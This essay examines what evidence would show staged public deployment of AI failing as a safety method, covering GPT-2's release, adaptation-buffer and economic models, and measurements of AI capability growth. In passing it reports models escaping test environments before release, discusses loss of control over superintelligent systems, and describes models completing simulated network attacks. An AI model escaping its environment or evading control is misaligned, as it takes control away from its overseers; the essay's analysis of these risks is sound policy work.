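# What evidence would show that staged public deployment of AI is failing as a safety method

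## What staged public deployment promises, and what would count against it

Staged public deployment means releasing artificial intelligence to the public in steps, so that people can observe each step and adjust to it before the next. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, calls this iterative deployment. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), counted it among the most important things the company has figured out. The safety case for it is that developers learn from real use what they could not have learned in a laboratory, and that a public that has lived with a series of weaker systems will cope better with a strong one than a public without that experience.

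Instead of deploying a model in stages, a developer could hold it back or release it in full on the first day. Whether staged deployment is safer than either alternative is a question of fact, though much of the public debate has been about temperament, with one side called reckless and the other alarmist. Answering that question requires saying beforehand what evidence would show that staged deployment is failing. The terms need to be clarified first, because people use the same words for different things.

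### Three practices under one name

One practice is to release a single model in stages. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, a language model (a program trained to predict the next word of a text) that could write several coherent paragraphs. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2 but withheld the full model, releasing only a much smaller version with 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the worries: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives two main reasons for taking nine months. OpenAI could use its findings on the smaller models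 when it decided about the larger ones, and other people would have time to react. Researchers could work on countermeasures, and the public could learn to trust what it reads a little less.

OpenAI now mostly uses "iterative deployment" to mean releasing a series of ever stronger models, which differs from releasing one model in stages. The full GPT-2 already existed in February 2019, so OpenAI's researchers could study it in private while the public used smaller versions. In a series, whatever developers learn from the current model has to hold for a next model that does not exist yet and may be trained in a new way.

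Early access gives a model to selected users, such as software defenders, before others can use it. OpenAI also did some of this in 2019, when it shared the two largest versions of GPT-2 with partners in AI and security while the public had only the smaller ones. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports a stricter request from June 2026, when the Trump administration wanted OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved customer by customer because of security concerns. The usual argument for early access is that it gives defenders a head start. Greg Brockman of OpenAI speaks of a "defenders window", which his colleague Chris Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, explained as a limited period in which defenders can use the best AI to strengthen critical systems before strong offensive abilities become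 widespread. This head start may be very valuable, but it gives the general public no practice, so evidence that early access works is not evidence that public release does.

Whether a developer can take a model back matters for all three. Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options in six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. She treats staging as a level of its own, although a developer can also stage hosted access or downloads. A company that hosts its model can watch how people use it and cut off their access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters outside the developer's monitoring, and no one can recall them. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, so it could decline to take the next step but could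 not undo the previous one. A plan to stage can also break down. In 2022 Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion, intending to release the parameters later, but the parameters leaked 12 days after that.

### OpenAI's argument and the quarrel over GPT-2

The current version of the argument comes from OpenAI's early 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment*. It starts from a change in OpenAI's view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks about as well as a person. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, with systems going from toy problems to changing the world. It now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

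Safety policy depends on whether AI advances suddenly or continuously. If the advance will be sudden, today's weak systems are useful only for rehearsal, and it makes sense to treat them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". If it is continuous, the current system is similar enough to the next one that developers can learn from it how to make the next one safe. Real use reveals threats that guide research on safeguards, while society gets used to each new level of ability. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

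OpenAI has qualified this argument more than its critics tend to acknowledge. The company's staff wrote that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are useful but "not definitive" for future systems, and that some models might one day go only to trusted users or into constrained environments. Altman's April 2026 restatement adds that iterative deployment is not meant to be the only safety strategy, and that society and technology change together, which "requires time". OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes a scenario in which the argument would not hold, because superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might develop and spread so fast that society could not adapt in the "normal way". By 30 November 2026 the company had gone further, calling in *People must remain in control of the future* for continued work on smarter AI and for limits on how capable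 superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and helped to handle the GPT-2 release, made the sharpest objection to the 2025 post, in which OpenAI used GPT-2 as its example of the old, overcautious approach. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported his reply that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, since OpenAI had put the model out incrementally and shared lessons at each step. Brundage also said that none of the caution rested on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

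The 2019 documents support his account of the motives. OpenAI said it was worried about spam, impersonation and fake news, and the documents show little sign of a theory of sudden AGI. They support his account of the plan less clearly. In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. The phrase "staged release" first appeared in a May update, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of the company's stance. So OpenAI withheld the full model first and worked out the staging afterwards. In 2026 Altman gave some support to each side when he called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but said it had led the company to discover iterative deployment.

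Brundage was mainly concerned with what OpenAI might do with this history. He saw "a burden of proof being set up" under which anyone with a concern would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and otherwise the company would keep shipping. The GPT-2 record can be used to argue for or against that burden. OpenAI waited, saw almost no misuse, and released the model. People who see wasted caution will ask for strong proof of danger next time, while those who see a careful test that happened to come out well will ask the next developer for proof of safety. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the latter view, arguing that the fears look silly only in hindsight and that the point of going gradually was to test them while it was still possible to stop. OpenAI's formal rules are stricter than the tone of its post. Under the 2025 version of its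 *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks, so above that threshold the burden of proof is, at least on paper, on those who want to release.

### Five conditions

Staged public deployment works only if five conditions all hold: the steps are small, harm becomes visible while it is still small, someone responds, the response arrives in time, and the lessons carry over to the next model. Noticing a harm early does no good if nobody acts on it, and a quick fix does little if it fails in the next model.

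How big a step is depends on what one measures. Each version of GPT-2 had between two and three times as many parameters as the one before. But when researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the smallness of that last increase as a reason to go ahead, which is how supporters say the method should work, with developers measuring each step before they take it. A large jump, in which a new model can do dangerous things that its predecessor showed little sign of, would count against the method. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little from one to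 the next. By September 2026 Lehane was himself writing of a "recent jump in capabilities", and gave it as the reason OpenAI now backed state bills that it had earlier declined to endorse. The phrase comes from an executive's policy essay and is not a measurement, but it does not fit well with the picture of steady growth.

Steps can also be large without any jump in the technology. Capability overhang is ability that already exists but the public has not yet encountered, because a developer has not released it, nobody has yet drawn it out of a model, or people have not started using it. Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, may improve smoothly month by month while most people go on using AI as a better search engine and adapt only to that use. When a new product or a clever technique gives everyone access to the rest of the ability, they take many steps at once. OpenAI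 said in November 2025 that the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "is immense". The company mainly meant that AI has untapped benefits, but it was also admitting a problem with the first condition.

Next, harm has to be visible. Silent misuse, meaning harmful use that no developer, victim or authority detects or reports, would count against this condition. It is hard to look for because nobody has a record of it, and the GPT-2 release shows how a careful search can miss it. OpenAI's staff sorted possible abusers into three tiers by skill and resources, and watched online forums where the lower two tiers talk. They found some discussion of misuse, little technical understanding and no clear sharing of malicious code. They could say very little about the top tier, which includes state-sponsored groups. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that such groups are hard to monitor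 and that OpenAI could not devote significant resources to them. The finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" was therefore fairly good evidence about the lower tiers but poor evidence about the top tier, which had the most means to do harm.

Once a harm is visible, someone has to act on it. In OpenAI's account, part of that work falls to the developer, which changes its safeguards, and part to "society", which is harder to hold responsible. As early as February 2019, OpenAI was suggesting that governments monitor the effects of AI and measure its progress more systematically. The method therefore depends on legislatures, schools, employers and police forces that never agreed to take part. It would count against the method if those responsible acknowledged a harm, had the power to reduce it, and left it alone through one release after another. A single case of inaction proves little, because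 a government may reasonably decide that a harm is too small to act on.

Staged public deployment is most vulnerable on timing. Adaptation, following Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues' *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), means changes in society that reduce the harm done by a given AI capability at a given level of availability. It includes teaching bank staff to distrust a familiar voice on the telephone, but not keeping voice-cloning software off the market. Adaptation lag is the time between a capability or harm becoming known and an effective defense being in place. This lag can be compared with the adaptation buffer, which the policy researcher Helen Toner defines in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* as the time between a capability first appearing in a leading model and its becoming widely available.

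The condition fails when the lag is longer than the buffer. Strictly, the two clocks start at different moments, because a capability can sit in a leading model for a while before anyone knows about it. If *d* is that delay, *L* the lag and *B* the buffer, then society faces the widespread capability undefended for a period of

*d* + *L* − *B*

whenever the sum is positive. Suppose people take three months to notice a capability and twelve more to build a defense, and that open-weight models acquire it nine months after its first appearance. The exposed period is six months. Releasing a model in public can shorten *d*, because more people are looking, and perhaps *L*, because more people are worried. It can also shorten *B*, if competitors learn from the release how to copy it. Whether the trade is a good one will differ from case to case.

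GPT-2 was a small example of this race, and the defense was not ready in time. In August 2019 OpenAI estimated that software to detect machine-written text, one of the defenses under development, would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be usable. In November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. The company said this was not good enough to rely on alone, but it released the model anyway. Waiting would have helped little by then, because more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and larger language models were already public. The lag exceeded the buffer, and the most likely reason it did no visible harm is that the capability was not very dangerous. With a more dangerous one, the same sequence of events would be a serious failure.

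The last condition is that lessons from one model still apply to the next. It would count against staged deployment if a developer documented a fault, announced a remedy, and then released a later system with the same fault. New faults in new models would not count against it, since the method expects them. OpenAI's remark that earlier insights are "not definitive" for new training methods is sensible, but it weakens the argument from continuity, because learning from the current system was supposed to make the next one safe. How much carries over has to be checked case by case.

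### Why harm alone does not settle it

An incident here means an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, though the databases that collect incidents differ on the exact definition. A high count of incidents after a release does not by itself show that staged deployment has failed, because the method is supposed to involve some exposure to harm. Its supporters accept small harms now in the hope of preventing larger ones later. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, came close to treating that exposure as failure when he told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". He had a point that gradual rollouts may expose people to dangerous abilities before anyone has fully dealt with them.

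Staged deployment has to be judged against what would have happened without it. Suppose a staged release leads to forty frauds in its first year. Had the developer withheld the model, there might have been none until a rival released an open-weight version the next year and an unprepared public suffered four hundred. Or there might have been no rival, in which case the release caused forty frauds without preventing any. The count is forty in both cases, so telling them apart requires an estimate of the alternative, drawn from a comparison group, an earlier period, or a place or industry where the release went differently. Some incidents don't belong in this comparison. By August 2026, several models had escaped their test environments before any release, and withholding them from the public would not have prevented those escapes.

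A staged release that causes little trouble might have caused little without staging. GPT-2 caused little visible trouble, either during its staged release or after the full model was available to anyone. It very likely would have caused little if OpenAI had released it whole in February 2019, as critics demanded in an open letter. The episode shows that a developer can stage a release with tolerable drawbacks, but it can't show that staging prevented harm, because there was probably little to prevent.

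Harm alone is almost enough to show that staged deployment is failing only when it is too large or too permanent for any lesson to outweigh it. Altman mentions models that make it easier to create a new pathogen. If someone used a publicly released model to create one, and could not have done so without it, few people would accept improvements to the next model as a justification.

The claim that staged deployment works as a safety method cannot be tested if every outcome counts in its favor. A supporter can say that a quiet release shows gradual deployment is working, and that a bad one taught society something valuable while the stakes were still low. These outcomes cannot both be evidence for the method. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and its absence must then be less probable when the hypothesis is true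 than when it is false. So if a quiet release counts in favor of staged deployment, trouble must count at least somewhat against it. Critics can make the same mistake by attributing every quiet release to luck.

"Lesson" should be defined so that a lesson can fail to happen. A harm has taught a lesson if one can name what people learned, what they changed because of it, and whether the change held when the next model came. Mowshowitz makes a related demand, that iterative deployment can be great "if and only if" developers use it partly to find out when to stop. OpenAI has accepted this in principle from the beginning. In August 2019 it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plan to release the full GPT-2, though it did not say how much misuse would be enough. In August 2026 it slowed development of a coming model until the right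 safeguards were in place, saying it could not "rule out" that the model had reached OpenAI's "critical" level of hacking ability (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). But internal testing prompted that slowdown. A stop prompted by public use of an earlier model would be much better evidence that deployment teaches developers what its defenders say it does.

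## When gradual release should work, according to theory

The case for gradual release starts from the fact that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching an older model's performance rapidly gets cheaper. By one estimate, OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, Bernardi and colleagues note, Mosaic was advertising the same performance for a tenth of that. But dangerous abilities remain dangerous after newer models surpass them. If a model can help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, restricting only the most advanced models protects people only while that model counts as advanced. Toner estimates that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

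She concludes that governments cannot keep such an ability out of circulation indefinitely, at least not by means a free society should accept. She compares this to an imaginary world where a bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Governments can, however, use the adaptation buffer, the time before the ability spreads when people already know what attackers will soon be able to do. Much of the work needs no AI, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and planning how an economy would recover from a large cyberattack.

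Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread a little, which she favors as long as nobody mistakes it for a permanent solution. The other is to learn of the danger earlier. She points to OpenAI's report on its research agent Deep Research, in which the company described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She took that to mean the buffer had already begun.

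That warning came from OpenAI's own tests and did not depend on public use of the model. Toner's argument requires a gap between the newest models and those that anyone can run, which a developer could also provide by testing in private and publishing its findings. Public release adds something only if users discover abilities that testers missed, or if people who would have ignored a report act after seeing the model at work.

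### Using the time

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a chain. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it harmfully, a first harm follows, and then the wider damage. Staged release slows the spread, while adaptation makes the later links less likely or less damaging. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff to steal its secrets. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so the criminal sends fewer emails. It can train the staff and let very few of them open sensitive files, so fewer emails succeed. It can also keep false documents on its servers, so a successful thief learns less.

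Putting such measures in place takes a cycle of three steps: identify and assess the risks, find and compare possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work, which leads back to the first step. The paper defines resilience as a society's capacity to keep doing this. It recommends staged release because this gives people more time for the cycle and lets developers watch how a limited group uses a model. But watching users helps mostly with the first step, and the history of public health suggests that this step is seldom the slow one. For example, people took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

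A small calculation shows how much depends on speed. As an illustration, suppose that the time needed to protect a system follows an exponential distribution with a median of 3 months: half the systems are safe after three months, half of the rest after another three, and so on. If *B* is the buffer and *m* the median, the share still unprotected when the capability becomes widespread is

(1/2)^(*B*/*m*)

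A buffer of 3 months leaves 50% of systems unprotected, and a buffer of 4.5 months leaves about 35%. Reducing the share to 5% takes about 13 months. These figures assume that defenders start at once. If they need six weeks to notice the capability, a buffer of 4.5 months leaves only 3 months to act, and the unprotected share rises to 50%.

Since only the ratio of *B* to *m* matters, public release helps when it shortens the work of defense by a larger proportion than it shortens the buffer. A release can shorten the buffer by giving competitors something to copy and by attracting investment. Mowshowitz sees the launch of ChatGPT mainly as the trigger for investment and use across the industry. Suppose that release shortens the buffer from 4.5 months to 3.5. If the publicity also brings the median down from 3 months to 2, the unprotected share falls from 35% to 30%. If the median falls only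 to 2.5 months, the share rises to 38%, and the developer would have done better to warn people quietly.

The exponential curve overstates how well defenders do, because it approaches full protection over time. If the owners of a tenth of all systems never update them, the exposed share will not fall below 10%, however long the buffer is.

### Two economic models that disagree

So far, this section has treated the danger as known and only its timing as uncertain. Economists have also studied how fast to adopt a technology when nobody yet knows whether it will prove harmful, and they have reached opposite conclusions.

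In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Their example is language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after they had clearly harmed learning. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming.

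A planner who cares about the whole society should switch a sector over once the gain outweighs the risk of getting stuck. When the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the condition is

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the extra output now, where *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the outputs of the new and old technologies. On the right side, *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the value today of a stuck sector's net loss, which is the old output it has given up, plus damage of *D* times the new output, minus the new output itself. The new and old outputs grow at rates *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ, and *ρ* is the planner's discount rate.

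As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so the sectors with the least to lose switch first and riskier ones follow at an increasing pace. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of disaster starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors cannot switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

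When the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage if it turns out badly, and when the eventual benefits are enormous, delaying them slightly does comparatively little harm. When the possible damage is small, a technology that improves faster should spread faster.

This is gradual adoption, but hardly what AI companies practice. A company can release its models in steps and still go much too fast. For the slower-growing technology, the formula has no sector adopting until about year 18, partly because the two technologies start out equally good and partly because years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety. Eighteen such years lower the probability of disaster only from 20% to about 9%. The planner also stages adoption by sector, starting where mistakes do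 the least damage, whereas a company that releases a general chatbot offers it to schools, banks and hospitals on the same day. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, and possibly in the wrong order.

The results of Acemoglu and Lensman's model depend heavily on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. They adopt this assumption for simplicity, noting that many misuses can come to light before adoption is widespread, but concede that early use might speed up learning. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the alternative, in which people find out about harm only by using AI.

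His model has two periods. Adoption brings a benefit *b* per unit and, with probability *μ*, also a larger damage *D*. In the first period the planner chooses a share *x* between nothing and full adoption. If AI is harmful, the harm comes to light with probability *x*, so wider use means a better chance of finding out. If nothing comes to light, the planner's estimate of the danger falls to *μ*(1 − *x*)/(1 − *μx*). Where adoption can be undone, full adoption at once is best as long as

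*μ* ≤ (1 + *β*)*b*/(*D* + *βb*)

with *β* for the weight the planner gives to the second period. (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoffs give a plus.) Without any chance to learn, the limit would be *b*/*D*, which is lower. The planner accepts an expected loss now because it buys information for later.

Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage 4 and the weight 0.9. A planner who could not learn from use would adopt AI only if the probability of harm were below 25%. If the planner could learn from use and easily reverse adoption, the limit would rise to about 39%. At a probability of 35%, full adoption loses 0.4 on average in the first period, but the 65% chance of continuing with a technology by then known to be safe is worth 0.585, so adoption is worthwhile overall.

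If adoption is permanent, a planner facing a 35% probability of harm should not adopt AI at all. At 27%, the planner should adopt about 45% of the way, while a planner unable to learn would adopt nothing. At 20%, the planner should adopt about 69% of the way, while a planner unable to learn would adopt fully. But if laboratory tests had better than a 37% chance of finding the harm within the first period, without anyone using the technology, even the planner at 20% should wait for the results. The benefits and dangers are the same in each version, and only the source of knowledge differs. The table gives Gans's general results for how the chance to learn changes the best amount of early adoption.

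| How people learn | Adoption can be undone | Adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Only from use | Adopt more | Adopt less if AI looks worthwhile on present evidence; perhaps more if it does not |
| From tests, as time passes | No change | Adopt less if AI looks worthwhile; no change if it does not |

Gans's work supports iterative deployment insofar as he argues that real use reveals effects laboratories miss, because they appear only once many people have changed their behavior. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in the short term but have broader effects on behavior once a company deploys it. But in his model, partial adoption is the best choice only when people learn from use and cannot undo adoption. If they can undo it, the planner should either release everything on the first day or release nothing.

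Gans also assumes that a tenth of the use gives a tenth of the chance of finding a harm, but for many harms a small trial has a better chance than that. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 100,000 and somebody notices every case. Releasing it to 500,000 people would reveal the harm with a probability above 99%, and millions more users would add almost nothing to that chance. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans himself recommended more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a related policy in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that taxes on harm fail to produce the best outcome because a regulator cannot see what developers privately expect of their systems. Instead, the regulator should first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a restricted trial, and after a trial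 should either allow release or withdraw the system.

### When the next model is different

All of this assumes that what people learn from current systems will still be true of later ones. Mowshowitz doubts it. He agrees with OpenAI that releasing models is helpful for now, given proper precautions, and he would let a company move much faster with a hosted model than with an open one, because the company has better options if something goes wrong. But he rejects the inference that progress will be continuous and that each system will therefore prepare us for the next. He lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and Deep Research as plausible examples of sudden change so far.

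That list reflects his impressions of the releases, which are weak evidence about the size of the steps. But his objection does not require jumps in ability. He mentions "o-ring" arguments, according to which AI is of limited use as long as a person must remain involved, so removing the last need for that person changes a great deal. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. An AI system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the whole job 36% of the time, and someone has to supervise it. At 99% per step it finishes 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 98%. The improvement per step is smooth and rather small, but for an employer or a criminal, the last system differs in kind from the first. Years of supervising the first would have taught them little about what happens when nobody supervises.

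Mowshowitz thinks it quite likely that safeguards will stop working at the same point that their failure becomes much more dangerous, because greater ability causes both. A long record of harmless failures in weaker systems would then be misleading. He also objects to waiting for visible harm before responding. If a harm doubles every four months and the response takes a year, the harm will be eight times as large when the response arrives as it was when people decided to act, and a response designed for the original harm would fall far short.

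Toner puts similar limits on her own argument. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Several dangers might also arrive together. In the earlier illustration, one threat with a buffer of 4.5 months left 35% of systems exposed. If the same staff must deal with two threats at once and the work takes twice as long, 59% of systems are left exposed to each. Toner says she does not much like our chances if several new kinds of misuse, economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and a possible loss of control over superintelligent systems all come within a few years.

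She treats loss of control separately. She has much less confidence that adaptation would work there, because people have long experience with powerful tools in the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than themselves. The buffer also does not apply, because it is the time until an ability reaches people who would misuse it, and a system that escapes its developer's control is dangerous where it is first built.

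Permanent harm is a problem even when progress is slow. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some damage may depend on the path events take. For example, mass unemployment could cause political instability that is harder to repair than the early stages of automation would have been to manage. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in the same units as output, so a large enough gain can offset any loss, but they acknowledge that this may not hold when human existence is at risk. Their argument for proceeding slowly therefore does not establish that we should proceed at all when the risk is extinction.

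### Does slow diffusion give society time?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI is progressing rapidly but still expect society to have time to adapt. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates the invention of new methods from the making of products, the decision to use them, and their spread through the economy. They expect the large effects to take decades, as electricity's did, because each stage has its own limits on speed. A later guide in their newsletter of the same name gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks. They argue that a long chain of causes lies between a new ability and its effect on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it.

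If they are right, there is much less reason to worry about jumps, because a model may improve suddenly while hospitals, courts and accounting firms take years to change how they work. But the guide goes too far in saying that risks materialize when AI is deployed and not when it is developed. In 2026, models caused trouble outside the laboratory while still being tested.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that misuse does not fit the picture of slow diffusion either. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they point out that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. They also put the gap between the most advanced and the publicly available abilities at a few months at most. Slow diffusion can even make misuse harder to defend against, because a school or hospital that needs years to adopt AI is also slow to adopt defenses, while a small criminal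 group can start using a new model on the day it appears. Gradual release should therefore work best against harms that depend on organizations adopting AI, such as job losses, and worst against misuse by people acting outside such organizations.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders can often use the same tools better than those who would misuse them. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. These programs are now used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems being tested. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that teenagers could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They would rather have governments pay to defend such places against attacks from any source than restrict what AI companies can release.

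By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were putting more weight on how much has to change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They still think people and organizations will set the pace of change, but they also call for "dramatic institutional change" and consider resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They criticize AI executives for ignoring everything that slows technology down, and people who want to preserve existing institutions unchanged for treating delay as an end in itself. They accept, however, that slowing change can provide valuable time.

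Neglect of adaptation is a serious problem for an argument that relies on it. Kapoor and Narayanan say resilience is neglected because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government does not provide easily, whereas restricting a few companies takes only an order from the executive. That may explain why adaptation has lagged, but it does not lengthen the buffer. If restrictions can gain only a few months, they argue, investment in defenses is the urgent priority. Much of that investment would have to come before a dangerous model is released, and so before there is any public experience of it to learn from.

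## What tests show about the speed of AI progress and unused capability

How much defenders can do before a dangerous model arrives depends on how fast AI improves, how evenly it improves, and how soon anyone can get the same ability. Researchers can measure all three, but not well.

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, counted in the working time of a human expert, at which a model should succeed with a given reliability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, pays skilled people to do software tasks and times them, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes an expert, *h* the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* a number for how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, the chance of success is

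1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half. The 80% time horizon is shorter; if *β* is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Both horizons describe how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, since models usually finish much faster than people. A single horizon also doesn't show how uneven a model's performance is. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent only on the rest.

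Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the best horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. The pace has been faster since late 2024. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's figures for that period.

These growth rates are more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem, which is that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that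 take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The size of each step in capability depends on both the speed of progress and the time between releases. If horizons double every 4.2 months, those of two models released 2.5 months apart should differ by a factor of about 1.5. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 about 2.5 months apart, and METR estimated their 50% horizons at about 5 and 12 hours, a factor of 2.4. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the increase could have been anywhere from almost nothing to thirteenfold. In January, Cotra had given a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, but by early March she thought that forecast was much too conservative.

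### Small steps on average, a large one in hacking

Epoch AI, a research institute, puts models' scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) onto a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the result depends less on any one set of tasks. OpenAI's main releases over eight months scored as follows.

| Model | Release | Index score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
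| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.7 | 147.0–156.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 | 150.9–161.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 153.1–164.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 156.1 | 153.4–164.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.2 | 155.4–165.8 |

The largest step is four points, and every model's range overlaps with its predecessor's. By this measure, OpenAI took small steps in quick succession, as it says it does.

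However, an average over many subjects can hide a sharp rise in one of them, and AI hacking ability rose sharply in the spring of 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the time horizon to tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It uses the 80% horizon and limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task to keep results comparable over time. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

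In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, which multiplies it by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, which multiplies it by 5.9 in a year. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 far exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because the two models were near the limit of what the test could measure. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

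AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). According to Epoch, people who had argued that the two models were equally good were looking at an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

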